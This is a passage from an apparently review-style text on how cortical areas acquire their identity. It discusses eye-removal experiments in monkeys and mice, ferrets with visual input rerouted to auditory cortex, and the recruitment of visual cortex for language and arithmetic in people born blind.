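Removing the eyes of fetal monkeys, the experiment that O'Leary and Rakic interpreted differently, has a larger effect than it does in mice. The lateral geniculate nucleus loses about half its neurons, and V1 loses a similar share of its neurons and surface area. But the remaining part of V1 has layers of the usual thickness, the usual number of neurons in each column, and the area's characteristic chemical receptors and repeating functional units.

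The strip outside the new border contains many neurons with axons to the opposite hemisphere. O'Leary argued that these axons were not temporary connections the strip had failed to lose, because V1 in macaques apparently lacks such neurons even during development. He also argued that cell death could not explain the smaller V1, because death throughout the area would have thinned the cortex and nobody had ever seen whole columns die.

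His remaining argument was that the surgery could not have reduced the number of neurons because they had all formed by then. But the surgeons operated in the third month of gestation, which ends around day 90, and by Rakic's dating V1 in monkeys gains neurons until about day 100. If thalamic fibers make progenitors divide faster, as Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori's evidence suggests, losing half of those fibers could have reduced the number of neurons produced. V1 might then have become smaller partly because less tissue formed and partly because some of its tissue changed identity.

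### Cell types after eye removal in mice

Researchers need to measure many cells across the whole cortex to tell whether an area's border has moved or the area itself has changed. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, did this by reading gene activity directly in slices of brain. They measured 104 genes, chosen to distinguish types of neuron, in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse hemispheres. About 4.2 million of the cells were cortical neurons.

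The researchers first examined one normal hemisphere. They sorted its excitatory neurons into finely divided types and found that no type was confined to a single area. A typical type occurred in 6 to 12 of the 37 areas they examined. The areas differed in their proportions of these types, which often changed abruptly near the borders on a standard brain map. When the team divided the cortex into small blocks, a computer program correctly identified a block's area 69 percent of the time from its mix of types and 75 percent of the time from its overall gene activity. With shuffled data, it was right 8 percent of the time.

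Areas with similar mixes formed larger groups, which Chen and colleagues call modules. One contains the visual and auditory areas, another the areas for touch and movement, and others cover association areas and the inner and outer edges of the cortex. The modules largely matched groups of densely interconnected areas that earlier researchers had identified.

The team then removed both eyes from four mice one day after birth and compared their brains at four weeks with those of four littermates that had undergone sham surgery. In measurements of 104 genes, the team found no type of neuron that eye removal had created or eliminated. Eye removal did change the proportions of the types, most of all in V1, where 16 types became more or less common. The team used another program to identify which blocks came from blinded mice. It worked well in V1, moderately well in two neighboring visual areas,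 and barely or not at all elsewhere.

To find out what V1 had become more like, the team matched each block to the 20 blocks with the most similar mix of types in normal mice from other litters. They used these matches to score how strongly the blocks of one area resembled a target area. The score is the chance that a block from the first area resembles the target more than a block from elsewhere does, so 0.5 means no particular resemblance and 1 means that blocks from the first area always resemble the target more.

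| Blocks from | Resemblance to normal | Sighted mice | Blinded mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | V1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| V1 | Lateral visual area | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| V1 | Posteromedial visual area | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Lateral visual area | Lateral visual area | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Posteromedial visual area | Posteromedial visual area | 0.88 | 0.94 |

V1 had thus become more like its neighbors while keeping its own identity. Among those neighbors, the lateral area had become more like the auditory areas, and the posteromedial area more like regions nearer the midline. All these changes stayed within the module for vision and hearing.

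In the mice, V1 changed throughout, and it came to resemble the posteromedial area most near its center. A moving border would have had most effect at the edge, so the borders had not moved as O'Leary thought they had in monkeys. But the two experiments differ in timing as well as species. The monkeys lost their eyes long before birth, while in the mice the thalamic fibers had already reached the cortex.

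The mice also kept those fibers. *The effects of lifelong blindness on murine neuroanatomy and gene expression* found the visual relay nucleus still present, though small, 18 months after eye removal at birth. The surviving fibers probably explain why the effect was milder than in Chou and colleagues' mice, which lost the thalamic axons. Chen and colleagues infer that the physical connection from the thalamus is needed to define V1, and that activity from the eyes then refines the mix of cell types in V1 and its neighbors.

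That activity begins before a mouse can see, because its retinas produce spontaneous waves until its eyes open at about 12 days. Rearing mice in the dark removes vision but leaves the eyes in place, and its known effects are mainly on neurons in layers 2 and 3, whereas removing the eyes affected neurons in every layer from 2 to 6. Some of the shift therefore probably comes from losing retinal waves or cells in the thalamus, rather than vision.

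### Two stages, with exceptions

Most of these results fit the two-stage model of Cadwell and colleagues, in which broad regions form first and areas are then refined by activity, including activity from the thalamus. The model explains why the *Gbx2* mutants still have regions, why V1 without thalamic axons resembles secondary visual cortex, and why V1 in blinded mice shifts toward other visual areas rather than, say, motor cortex.

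The evidence for the first stage is less direct than for the second. Chen and colleagues propose that modules form independently of input from the sense organs, but they removed the eyes after birth, when the modules may already have existed. To show that input plays no part in forming them, researchers would need to make the same measurements in animals that lost their input before the thalamic fibers arrived.

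Some results also don't fit a strict division between the stages. Removing a mouse embryo's eyes enlarges S1, which belongs to a different module from V1, so input before birth can change the proportions of the broad regions. Transplanted visual cortex formed barrels, a structure typical of touch, which it should not have done if the first stage had committed it firmly to vision. The first stage may instead give each region a bias that normal input confirms and unusual input can partly override. Experimenters have also changed the input to auditory cortex by sending fibers from the eyes to the auditory thalamus.

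There are also exceptions in the other direction, where an early event in the cortex determines a fine detail of its input. In *Higher-order thalamocortical circuits are specified by embryonic cortical progenitor types*, Buchan, Gothard and colleagues (2024) compared neighboring layer 4 neurons in the mouse whisker region, some from intermediate progenitors and some from other progenitors. The cell bodies of both groups lay in similar positions relative to the barrels, but the neurons from intermediate progenitors had on average 26 percent of their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, in their own barrel, compared with 58 percent for the others. The neurons from intermediate progenitors also received stronger input from the higher-order touch nucleus and weaker input from the first-order one.

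The neurons from intermediate progenitors had less of the transcription factor Lhx2. When the researchers raised it to the level of the other group, 56 percent of the dendrites lay in the home barrel and the difference in thalamic input disappeared. A neuron's ancestry influenced which thalamic signals it received, whereas in the two-stage account the thalamic signals shape the neuron.

Both influences could operate in the same area, and a map of finished connections can't separate their effects. Ge, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Logic of Thalamic Inputs onto the Molecular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons*, traced fibers from different thalamic nuclei into the mouse visual cortex and found that each input contacts a characteristic mix of cell types. The fibers may have produced that mix, or they may have connected selectively to cells that already differed.

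## Ferrets with visual input sent to the auditory cortex

Removing an animal's eyes shows how the cortex develops without their signals, but not whether the pattern of those signals matters, because the cortex might only need a certain amount of activity from any source. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) raised this objection to visual deprivation studies in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, and added that many of these studies start after the relevant circuits have formed. Sur's laboratory at MIT instead made nerve fibers from the eyes of newborn ferrets grow into the auditory thalamus, so that the auditory cortex developed with visual signals.

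### Surgery on newborn ferrets

Ferrets are born after about 41 days of gestation, before thalamic fibers have entered the cortical layers where they will connect. Sharma and colleagues report that the fibers are waiting in the subplate at birth, while Desgent and Ptito (2012), in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, write that they arrive there two weeks later. By either account, a surgeon can change the signals before the cortex receives any of them. The mice that Chen and colleagues blinded were already past this point.

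Fibers from a ferret's eye normally run to the lateral geniculate nucleus and the superior colliculus. Signals from the ear reach the auditory thalamus through another midbrain structure, the inferior colliculus. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues, 1997) describes the operation. One day after birth, the surgeon cuts the fibers that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus and destroys the superior colliculus, one of the main targets of the retinal fibers. Some retinal fibers then grow into the space that the auditory fibers would have filled.

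Earlier versions of the surgery cut only the main auditory tract. Cutting the smaller routes as well made the rewiring more reliable. Destroying the lateral geniculate nucleus proved unnecessary, so the ferrets kept their normal visual pathway alongside the new one. The surgeon also left the fibers from the auditory thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, A1, in place, so signals from the eye reached A1 through the axons that would have carried signals from the ear.

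Angelucci and colleagues traced the retinal fibers in 33 rewired ferrets of different ages. In the youngest, fibers from the two eyes overlapped in the auditory thalamus. They later separated into clusters for each eye, on much the same schedule as in the visual thalamus. However, the auditory thalamus did not divide its own cells into a layer for each eye, as the visual thalamus does. Its cells kept their auditory arrangement, and the clusters took on the shape, size and orientation of the dendrites already there.

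### Orientation in the auditory cortex

*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) compared single neurons in rewired A1 with neurons in normal V1. The A1 neurons had larger receptive fields (the part of the visual field where a stimulus affects a neuron) and weaker responses. They were about as selective as V1 neurons for an edge's orientation and direction of movement.

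The same laboratory had already found a map of visual space in rewired A1, with neighboring neurons responding to neighboring parts of the visual field. A1 normally maps sound frequency, which changes along only one axis of the cortex, whereas the visual field has two dimensions.

V1 also has a map of orientation, in which neurons that prefer the same orientation lie together in patches called domains. At some points, the domains for all orientations meet like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues looked for such a map in A1 of four rewired ferrets. They showed the animals striped patterns, called gratings, at different angles and photographed the exposed cortex, whose active parts reflect slightly less light.

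The images showed both domains and pinwheels. Maps made from alternate trials differed by about 8.5 degrees, about as much as in V1 of three normal ferrets, so the pattern was not noise. In two normal ferrets, gratings produced no visible response in A1.

The researchers also recorded from individual neurons. To measure a neuron's selectivity, they treated its response *R* to each orientation θ as an arrow of length *R* pointing in the direction 2θ, and added the arrows together. (Doubling the angle makes 0 and 180 degrees, which are the same orientation, point the same way.) Dividing the length of the resulting arrow by the total response gives an index from 0 to 1:

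*selectivity* = |Σ *R*(θ) · exp(2*i*θ)| / Σ *R*(θ)

Suppose a neuron fires 10 times per second for vertical stripes, 5 times for each diagonal and not at all for horizontal stripes. The two diagonal arrows cancel, so the index is 10/20, or 0.5. A neuron that fires equally for every orientation scores 0. The researchers found no statistical difference in this index among 42 neurons in rewired A1, 31 in the neighboring anterior auditory field and 48 in normal V1.

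The map was less orderly than V1's, with larger and less regularly spaced domains. Sharply tuned neurons can therefore develop without a normal map. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which artificial stimulation of the optic nerve left ferrets with poorly tuned neurons in a normal-looking map. They caution that the stimulation began late in development.

### Connections within A1

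In V1, long horizontal connections tend to link domains that respond best to the same orientation. To see whether visual input had produced similar connections in A1, the team injected small amounts of a tracer that travels back along axons to their cell bodies. The labeled neurons show which parts of the cortex send fibers to the injection site.

| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
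| Patches of labeled neurons per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Size of the patches | Largest | Intermediate | Smallest |
| Long axis of the labeled region | Front to back | Midline to side | Midline to side |
| Regularity of the connections | Low | Intermediate | High |
| Pinwheels per square millimeter | No visual map found | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The connections in rewired A1 also followed the orientation map. Their locations correlated with the map for a given orientation at 0.62 when the injection lay within a domain for that orientation, and at 0.47 otherwise. In V1, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44. The estimate for A1 is rough because it comes from only four maps.

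Six of the 17 ferrets in the study had the surgery, and eleven were normal. None had lost auditory input without gaining visual input, so the loss of auditory input alone might explain some of the changes in A1's connections, but it could hardly explain why those connections linked neurons that preferred the same orientation of a visible edge.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between rewired A1 and V1 reflect limits on what activity can change. The signal from the eye may also contribute. They report that most retinal fibers to the rewired pathway come from W cells, while V1 depends on X and Y cells. Desgent and Ptito report that all three classes contribute to the new projections. If A1 receives a different mix of signals than V1 does, its less orderly map doesn't necessarily mean that auditory tissue is less able to form one.

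### Whether the ferrets responded to light or sound

Pressing on a closed eyelid can make a person see flashes without any light entering the eye. This fits the idea of "labeled lines", that activity in a sensory pathway always produces the same kind of sensation. If A1 is a labeled line for sound, a rewired ferret should hear the light that activates its A1. According to Georgia State University, Sarah Pallas began an experiment on this question in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it.

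The researchers rewired only one hemisphere of each ferret. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so one half of the field remained normal. The ferrets learned to go to one side for a reward after a sound and to the other side after a light, with the lights appearing only in the normal half. The researchers then presented lights in the other half, where the ferrets had received no training. If the ferrets had perceived these lights as sounds, they should have gone to the sound side, but they went to the light side.

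The ferrets could still have been using the ordinary visual pathway in the rewired hemisphere, so the researchers destroyed the lateral geniculate nucleus there, along with the lateral posterior nucleus, another part of the thalamus that receives extra retinal fibers after the surgery. The ferrets' performance hardly changed. Destroying the rewired A1 did impair their responses to the lights, and *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces these results for one ferret. The damage did not impair responses to sound, presumably because the other hemisphere could still process it.

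In another test, ferrets used the rewired pathway to tell apart gratings with stripes of different widths. Their vision was less sharp than that of normal ferrets.

This is strong evidence against labeled lines in their simplest form, because activity in A1 led the animals to make the response they had learned for light. It's unclear what the ferrets experienced, or how the rest of the brain came to interpret A1's activity. Each ferret had grown up with a working visual cortex in both hemispheres, so it could have learned that certain activity in A1 occurred when there was something to see. A harder test would use a ferret whose only vision since birth had come through A1.

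### Parallel experiments in hamsters

The method began with hamsters, which are also born with very immature brains. Desgent and Ptito credit Gerald Schneider with discovering that damage to the superior colliculus at birth makes retinal fibers grow into parts of the thalamus that normally receive few or none. Douglas Frost then directed the fibers to either the auditory thalamus or the ventrobasal complex, which relays touch, by removing the usual inputs to that target. Neurons in the corresponding auditory or somatosensory cortex responded to visual stimuli, and some were selective for orientation or movement.

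Some of the rewired hamsters had no visual cortex, yet they learned visual tasks as well as normal hamsters. When they lost their auditory cortex too, they became as blind as ordinary hamsters without a visual cortex. For these tasks, the auditory cortex had replaced the visual cortex. Sur drew a similar conclusion from the ferrets, but Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes him as saying that other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

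### What remained auditory

The auditory pathway kept much of its normal structure. Desgent and Ptito report that the fibers between the auditory thalamus and A1 still had the arrangement that normally maps sound frequency. The new map of visual space therefore had to form on wiring laid out for a frequency map.

Later work in Sur's laboratory looked at the genes that distinguish the auditory thalamus from the visual thalamus and found that removing the auditory input did not change this difference. The laboratory also found that animals learned to fear a visual cue differently when its signal came through the auditory pathway. A likely reason is that the pathway's outgoing connections kept some of their usual effects despite the change in input.

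It is much less clear whether A1 had become visual cortex by the standards of the transplant and gene-activity studies. Sharma and colleagues measured A1's responses and horizontal connections, which can change while a neuron keeps other traces of its original area. This may have happened in the transplanted visual cortex that formed barrels. The strong protocortex account correctly predicts that A1's responses would follow the new input. Researchers would need to compare the rewired A1's cell types and gene activity with those of V1 and normal A1 to show that the whole area's identity had also changed.

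### Three criteria for reorganization

Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists use the word "reorganization" too freely when describing blind people, amputees and rewired animals. They propose three criteria for reorganization. First, a cortical area must receive a new input or, in the motor cortex, produce a new output. Second, it must perform a computation it does not perform in a normal animal. Third, the new input and computation must both matter for the animal's behavior.

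They accept that the ferrets meet the first criterion, but only because surgery created the new route. Visual input may be somewhat less foreign to the auditory cortex than it sounds. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 percent of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are visually sensitive. But gratings had no visible effect on normal A1 in Sharma and colleagues' images, so the surgery at least made a weak influence far stronger.

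The orientation map appears to meet the second criterion. Makin and Krakauer's main objection concerns the third, because the ferrets only had to detect a light and distinguish it from a sound, and neither task requires neurons that prefer certain orientations. On this reading, A1 contributed its existing general ability to detect signals, and nobody showed that the ferrets used the new map.

This description omits the grating test, in which the ferrets had to see some spatial detail. But distinguishing wide stripes from narrow ones does not require a preference for orientation either, so the objection still holds. A more direct experiment would be to train rewired ferrets to tell stripes apart by their angle, then test whether the ability depends on A1.

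Makin and Krakauer think the orientation map formed because A1 and V1 have similar circuits. In both, thalamic fibers bring signals to layer 4, excitatory connections between cortical neurons amplify them, and inhibition from neighboring neurons adjusts the result. They quote the original investigators' suggestion that primary sensory areas may perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Roe and colleagues had also raised the possibility of shared circuits.

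Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganization does not exist and that a cortical area cannot take on a truly new function at any age. The ferret results do not fit so broad a claim well. Makin and Krakauer themselves list new long-range horizontal connections among the changes that researchers associate with reorganization, and visual input altered such connections in A1. The ferrets may also use the orientation map, since no behavioral test has checked whether they do.

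They have a stronger case when they warn against generalizing from surgery to natural injury. Most children who have a stroke around birth have lifelong impairments, so a young brain does not reassign its areas whenever that would help. Still, some rerouting happens without a surgeon directing it. Desgent and Ptito describe hamsters blinded at birth, in which auditory fibers grew into the visual thalamus and 63 percent of the V1 neurons tested responded to sound. Blind mole rats normally have a similar route from the auditory midbrain to the visual thalamus. These cases meet the first criterion, but a response to sound alone does not show that V1 performs a new computation.

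### How general the common process is

People who think the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, including some AI researchers, often cite the rewired ferrets. The experiments show that an area that normally processes sound can develop detailed visual responses if it receives visual signals early enough. The hamster work extends this to an area for touch. Orientation tuning is therefore convergent when retinal input goes to a different primary sensory area, but the density and regular spacing of V1's orientation map did not reappear.

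A single algorithm could explain this result, but so could the serial homology model of Cadwell and colleagues. If cortical areas are variations on one template, A1 and V1 should respond to the same input in similar ways. The areas need not share a general method of learning. Orientation tuning probably starts with a slight bias in the thalamic fibers that reach a neuron, and cortical circuits then amplify that bias. Two areas with the same amplifying circuit could produce similar tuning from visual input even if they learn other things by different rules.

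A1 is already so much like V1 that it is a poor place to test how far the similarity extends. Makin and Krakauer suggest the prefrontal cortex as a more revealing target because it lacks the typical circuitry of a primary sensory area. If visual signals sent there at an equally early stage produced orientation tuning, the case for a process common to the whole cortex would be much stronger. If the signals reached the prefrontal neurons in good order but produced no such tuning, this would suggest that the ferret result depends on features that only the primary sensory areas share.

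## Visual cortex in people born blind

Grammar and arithmetic activate the visual cortex of people born blind, although both have much less in common with seeing than hearing does. Their visual cortex developed without its usual input, and the signals that now reach it travel along connections the brain formed by itself, whereas the rewired ferrets had their nerve fibers rerouted by surgery.

### From braille to arithmetic

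Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Early studies found that V1 was active when blind people listened to complex sounds or read braille with their fingertips. Later studies found responses during tasks that have little to do with perception. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of deciding whether a sound is a word, producing a verb to go with a noun, and retrieving long-term memories.

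*Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* gives evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language itself, not only to sound or the effort of a task. The occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, contains V1 and many other visual areas. In the blind participants, the left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to control material with less linguistic content, even though the control tasks were harder. Its response also varied with speech sounds, word meanings and the way words combined into sentences.

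*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with the same 23 blind and 18 sighted people. To find regions for language, the researchers compared listening to sentences with listening to nonwords. For arithmetic, they compared judging whether two equations were equivalent with judging whether two sentences were. For control of behavior, they compared sounds that signaled people to withhold a response with sounds that signaled them to make one. Each comparison identified a region of visual cortex where the effect was stronger in the blind group.

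Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the blind people who were best at arithmetic had more activity in their visual cortex. As a group, however, the blind people did no better at arithmetic than sighted people.

Comparisons like these can confound the kind of task with its difficulty. In *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, Duymuş, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared hard and easy versions of several tasks in the same blind participants. The hard versions produced more activity across much of the visual cortex, and the areas most sensitive to difficulty in one task were also sensitive to it in the others. They proposed that the visual cortex in blind people joins the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in almost any demanding task.

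Difficulty doesn't explain why sentences produced a stronger response than harder control material, but it may explain part of the activity in other experiments. Xiao and colleagues point out that comparing hard and easy versions of a task can't show whether a region handles different tasks differently.

### Stimulation and injury

A scan can show brain activity without showing that the person relies on that activity. Experimenters can test this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disrupts the cortex with magnetic pulses. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which pulses to the back of the head doubled blind readers' braille errors, compared with pulses directed into the air. *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* reports that the readers could still tell they were touching braille but had trouble identifying the letters. *Neural specialization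 for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes another experiment, in which stimulation made people born blind worse at producing verbs, and most of their errors were in meaning.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that the braille result shows visual cortex taking over the sense of touch. Stimulating the visual cortex disrupted reading more than stimulating the somatosensory and motor region for the reading hand did, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. The errors could instead come from disrupted language processing. Repeated pulses also affect regions connected to the one under the coil, so the disruption might not come from V1.

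*Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* cites blind people who could no longer read braille after a stroke in the occipital cortex. Their general sense of touch was intact, and they could still use spoken language. The visual cortex therefore seems to be necessary for reading braille but not for ordinary speech. This doesn't rule out a contribution to speech, because the usual language areas were undamaged and may have been sufficient.

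People born blind may also be better than sighted people at understanding sentences. *Enhanced performance on a sentence comprehension task in congenitally blind adults* compared 25 blind and 52 sighted people on questions about who did what to whom. The advantage could come from using visual cortex for language or from a lifetime of relying on speech.

### Pluripotency and preserved computation

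Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that young cortex is "pluripotent", a term from stem cell research. She means that an area can initially take on very different cognitive functions, and that the information it receives determines which ones it acquires. She makes this argument in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) and in Saccone, Tian and Bedny's *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024). In a sighted child, signals from the eyes dominate the visual cortex. In a blind child, signals from frontal and parietal networks may dominate instead, and the visual cortex begins to share those networks' functions. The abstract that Bownds (2016) reproduces in *The brain basis of numerical thinking is different in congenitally blind people* describes how the number network "colonizes" parts of the visual cortex.

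If this flexibility is limited to early development, losing sight as an adult should have a weaker effect. Pant, Kanjlia and Bedny (2019), in *A sensitive period in the neural phenotype of language in blind individuals*, tested this prediction for sentences by comparing 22 people born blind with 16 who became blind as adults. Xiao and colleagues report that, across studies of this kind, responses to speech and arithmetic are stronger or more differentiated in people born blind. But the period of flexibility may extend beyond infancy. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* found extra occipital activity during mathematical thinking even in professional mathematicians who had lost their sight in childhood.

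The rival view is that an area keeps its computation and only the sense providing its input changes. In blind people, the visual motion area (V5 or MT) responds to moving sounds and moving touch, and touching a face activates a region that normally responds to seeing one. Parts of the visual cortex that normally process the location of visible objects help blind people locate sounds. Crollen and Collignon extend this view to arithmetic. They argue that numerical thinking in blind people uses regions that process visual space in sighted people, so the visual cortex may contribute a spatial computation that it would also have performed with sight.

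Experiments on deaf cats provide causal evidence for preserved computation. Deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating objects near the edge of their vision. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on three deaf and three hearing cats, in which researchers cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, temporarily silencing it. This reduced the deaf cats' visual performance to the level of the hearing cats but did not affect the hearing cats' vision, so the area in deaf cats was apparently still locating things, but by sight.

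### Nouns and verbs in a motion area

Language is harder to explain this way because grammar is not an obvious extension of any visual computation. In *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues (2025) tested whether visual areas represent grammar or the physical things that words refer to. Twenty blind and 20 sighted Polish speakers heard nouns and verbs and silently changed them from singular to plural. Some words were concrete, such as "a cup" and "to kick", some were abstract, such as "fairness" and "to think", and some were made up but had real grammatical endings.

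The researchers then used a computer program to predict, from the pattern of activity in an area, whether a person was hearing nouns or verbs. In V5/MT of the blind participants, the program was right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and no other visual area gave a reliable result. Accuracy in V5/MT was 55.9 percent for concrete words but no better than chance for abstract or made-up ones. Activity in the superior temporal cortex, a classic language region, distinguished nouns from verbs in all three categories.

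Urbaniak's team concluded that V5/MT represents the motion that words bring to mind. Concrete verbs usually name movements and concrete nouns usually name stationary objects, whereas nouns and verbs differ grammatically in every category. The program's accuracy across all the words was 5 percentage points (0.93 standard deviations) higher in the blind group than in the sighted group. But there was no clear evidence that the effect of word category differed between the groups, and after the researchers removed outliers, the sighted group showed a weaker version of the pattern too. This fits the idea that blindness strengthens a response that is already there.

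The evidence that grammar is absent is less convincing. In several visual areas of the blind participants, the program could distinguish made-up nouns from made-up verbs, which have grammar but no meaning. Urbaniak's team suggest that this might reflect surprise, and the program's failure with abstract words supports that explanation. But the participants heard only single words, so the visual cortex could still help combine words into sentences. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* raises this possibility to explain why it found so little information about word meaning in early visual areas.

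### Stronger inputs or new functions

Makin and Krakauer think blindness strengthens existing inputs to the visual cortex without giving it a new function. Some nonvisual signals also reach this cortex in sighted people, and Desgent and Ptito describe direct connections between auditory and visual cortex in sighted cats and monkeys. Blindness could weaken the inhibition that usually keeps such signals faint, or neurons could compensate for the missing visual input by amplifying what remains. In either case, a scan would show more activity even though the cortex had gained no new inputs.

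They add that the most reliable responses to sound and touch are in higher visual areas, several of which also process these senses in sighted people. They consider the evidence that V1 responds to grammar and arithmetic inconclusive, because the tasks in these experiments differ in too many ways at once.

Makin and Krakauer's last argument concerns children born with dense cataracts, some of whom had surgery as late as age 12. These children could see something immediately afterward and were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars appear unequal. Makin and Krakauer argue that restoring input to the visual cortex should have been useless at first if other functions had taken it over.

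Two possibilities weaken this argument. An area could acquire a second function without losing its first, and some light may have passed through the cataracts and helped the visual circuits develop. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge the residual light and point to fish whose visual circuits form without activity during development, but fish are a distant comparison for humans. Tian and colleagues also cite people who grew up blind, gained sight as adults, and had difficulty combining information from different senses.

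Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a strict definition of reorganization, but reply that amplified inputs do not seem enough to explain why parts of the visual cortex respond selectively to certain tasks or become more active as a task gets harder. They also cite the argument by Saccone and colleagues that an area may respond most strongly to the same category of things in blind and sighted people but compute different information about those things in each group.

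### The connections of newborns

If frontal signals give the visual cortex its new role, the connections that carry them may exist at birth, or they may strengthen because a person is blind. Tian and colleagues compared 30 adults born blind, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants, scanned on average less than three weeks after birth. They measured functional connectivity, the correlation between two regions' activity over time, while participants did no task. Two regions' activity can be correlated without a direct connection, for instance because a third region influences both.

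| | Sighted adults | Blind adults | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest coupling of secondary visual areas | Touch, movement and hearing areas | Prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
| Strongest coupling of V1 | Touch, movement and hearing areas | Prefrontal cortex | Nearly balanced |
| Preference for the prefrontal cortex of the same hemisphere | Weak or absent | Strong | Weak or absent |
| Matching of visual and frontal regions by task | Weak | Strong | No clear match |

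For the secondary visual areas, the infants' overall pattern of coupling correlated more strongly with that of blind adults (0.72) than with that of sighted adults (0.52). For V1, the two correlations (0.65 and 0.59) were too close to tell apart. The strong coupling between secondary visual areas and prefrontal cortex is therefore probably close to the starting state, and vision shifts it toward the other senses. The shift must take longer than a few weeks, because infants with longer exposure to light showed no sign of it.

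By contrast, the strong preference for the same hemisphere seems to develop because of blindness, as does much of the matching between regions with the same task. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes the visual cortex's role in language to Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

The infants' visual regions already differed somewhat in their coupling. All of them were coupled more strongly with the frontal regions for arithmetic and control than with the one for language, but the bias toward the arithmetic region was strongest in the part of visual cortex that responds to arithmetic in blind adults. These finer comparisons are uncertain because Tian's team had to fit maps from adult brains onto infant ones. Coupling at rest also doesn't show whether an infant's visual cortex responds to speech.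 Imaging Technology News (2015) reports that visual cortex responds to speech in blind children by early childhood.

Both sides can accept these results. Bedny's account requires frontal signals to reach the visual cortex early, and Makin and Krakauer's account requires the inputs to exist before blindness strengthens them. The two sides still disagree about what the visual cortex computes from those signals.

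### An experiment that could decide

To support pluripotency, researchers would need to find a part of the visual cortex in blind people that distinguishes grammatical structures even when the sentences are equally difficult and describe the same physical events. Disrupting this part with TMS should cause grammatical errors. If it impaired only the understanding of motion, shape or location, preserved computation would be the better explanation. The stimulation would also have to leave the frontal language areas unaffected, which current TMS studies cannot guarantee.

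Strokes could provide a natural version of the test. Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist at MIT who has worked with Bedny, predicted that a person born blind might keep much more language than a sighted person after a stroke in the left frontal cortex. Nobody had tested this prediction when Trafton reported it in *The Plastic Brain*. Even a positive result would be ambiguous. Pant and colleagues note that the usual language network is less concentrated in the left hemisphere in blind people, so the right hemisphere might preserve their language. Doctors would also have to check whether disrupting the patient's visual cortex took away the language that remained.

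### Similar places, different strengths

In people born blind, the parts of the visual cortex that respond to language and arithmetic are in partly similar places from person to person, probably because these people share long-range connections that exist before the functions do. Tian and colleagues located the visual cortex regions for language, arithmetic and control in one set of scans, then found in a separate set that each was coupled with the frontal region for the same task. They could not have found this if the functions were in unrelated places in different people.

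The visual cortex also keeps much of its internal layout. Xiao and colleagues report that even in people born without eyes, activity in V1 is coupled with activity in the neighboring areas V2 and V3, following the normal map of visual space.

The strength of the long-range coupling varies much more. In *The Role of Visual Experience in Individual Differences of Brain Connectivity*, Sen, Khalsa and colleagues (2022) compared 25 people born blind with 31 sighted people. The variance of V1's coupling with other visual areas and with the inferior frontal cortex was about three to six times as large in the blind group. Seventeen of the blind people shared a broad pattern that included coupling with the inferior frontal cortex, but they differed in their coupling with other frontal regions.

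Years of schooling accounted for some of the variation, correlating with the coupling between V1 and a left frontal region in blind people but not in sighted people. The correlation was less robust in a reanalysis that removed activity common to the whole brain, and it no longer stood out in a search of the entire cortex. Xiao and colleagues describe another study in which blind people's individual patterns of V1 coupling remained stable for about two years.

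Sen and colleagues infer that vision normally makes people's brains more alike, because the visual world has much the same statistical properties for all sighted people. If so, both shared experience and shared genes contribute to the similarity among sighted people's brains.

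## Face, scene and reading areas in the visual cortex

Most people who can read have a small area in the left visual cortex that responds more to written words than to other things they see, and it is in nearly the same place in each reader. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and few people could read until the last two centuries, so evolution is very unlikely to have produced an area for it. Areas for faces and scenes are just as consistent in position, but primates have needed to recognize both for millions of years, so evolution could have produced an inborn plan for them.

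Most of these areas belong to the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas used for visual recognition that runs from V1 along the underside of the brain. Neurons near the start respond to simple features, such as an edge in one small part of the visual field. Neurons further along combine these signals and respond to more complex shapes over larger parts of the field. The category-selective areas lie toward the far end. In humans, the best known is the fusiform face area. Macaques have several face areas, called face patches, in and around the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe.

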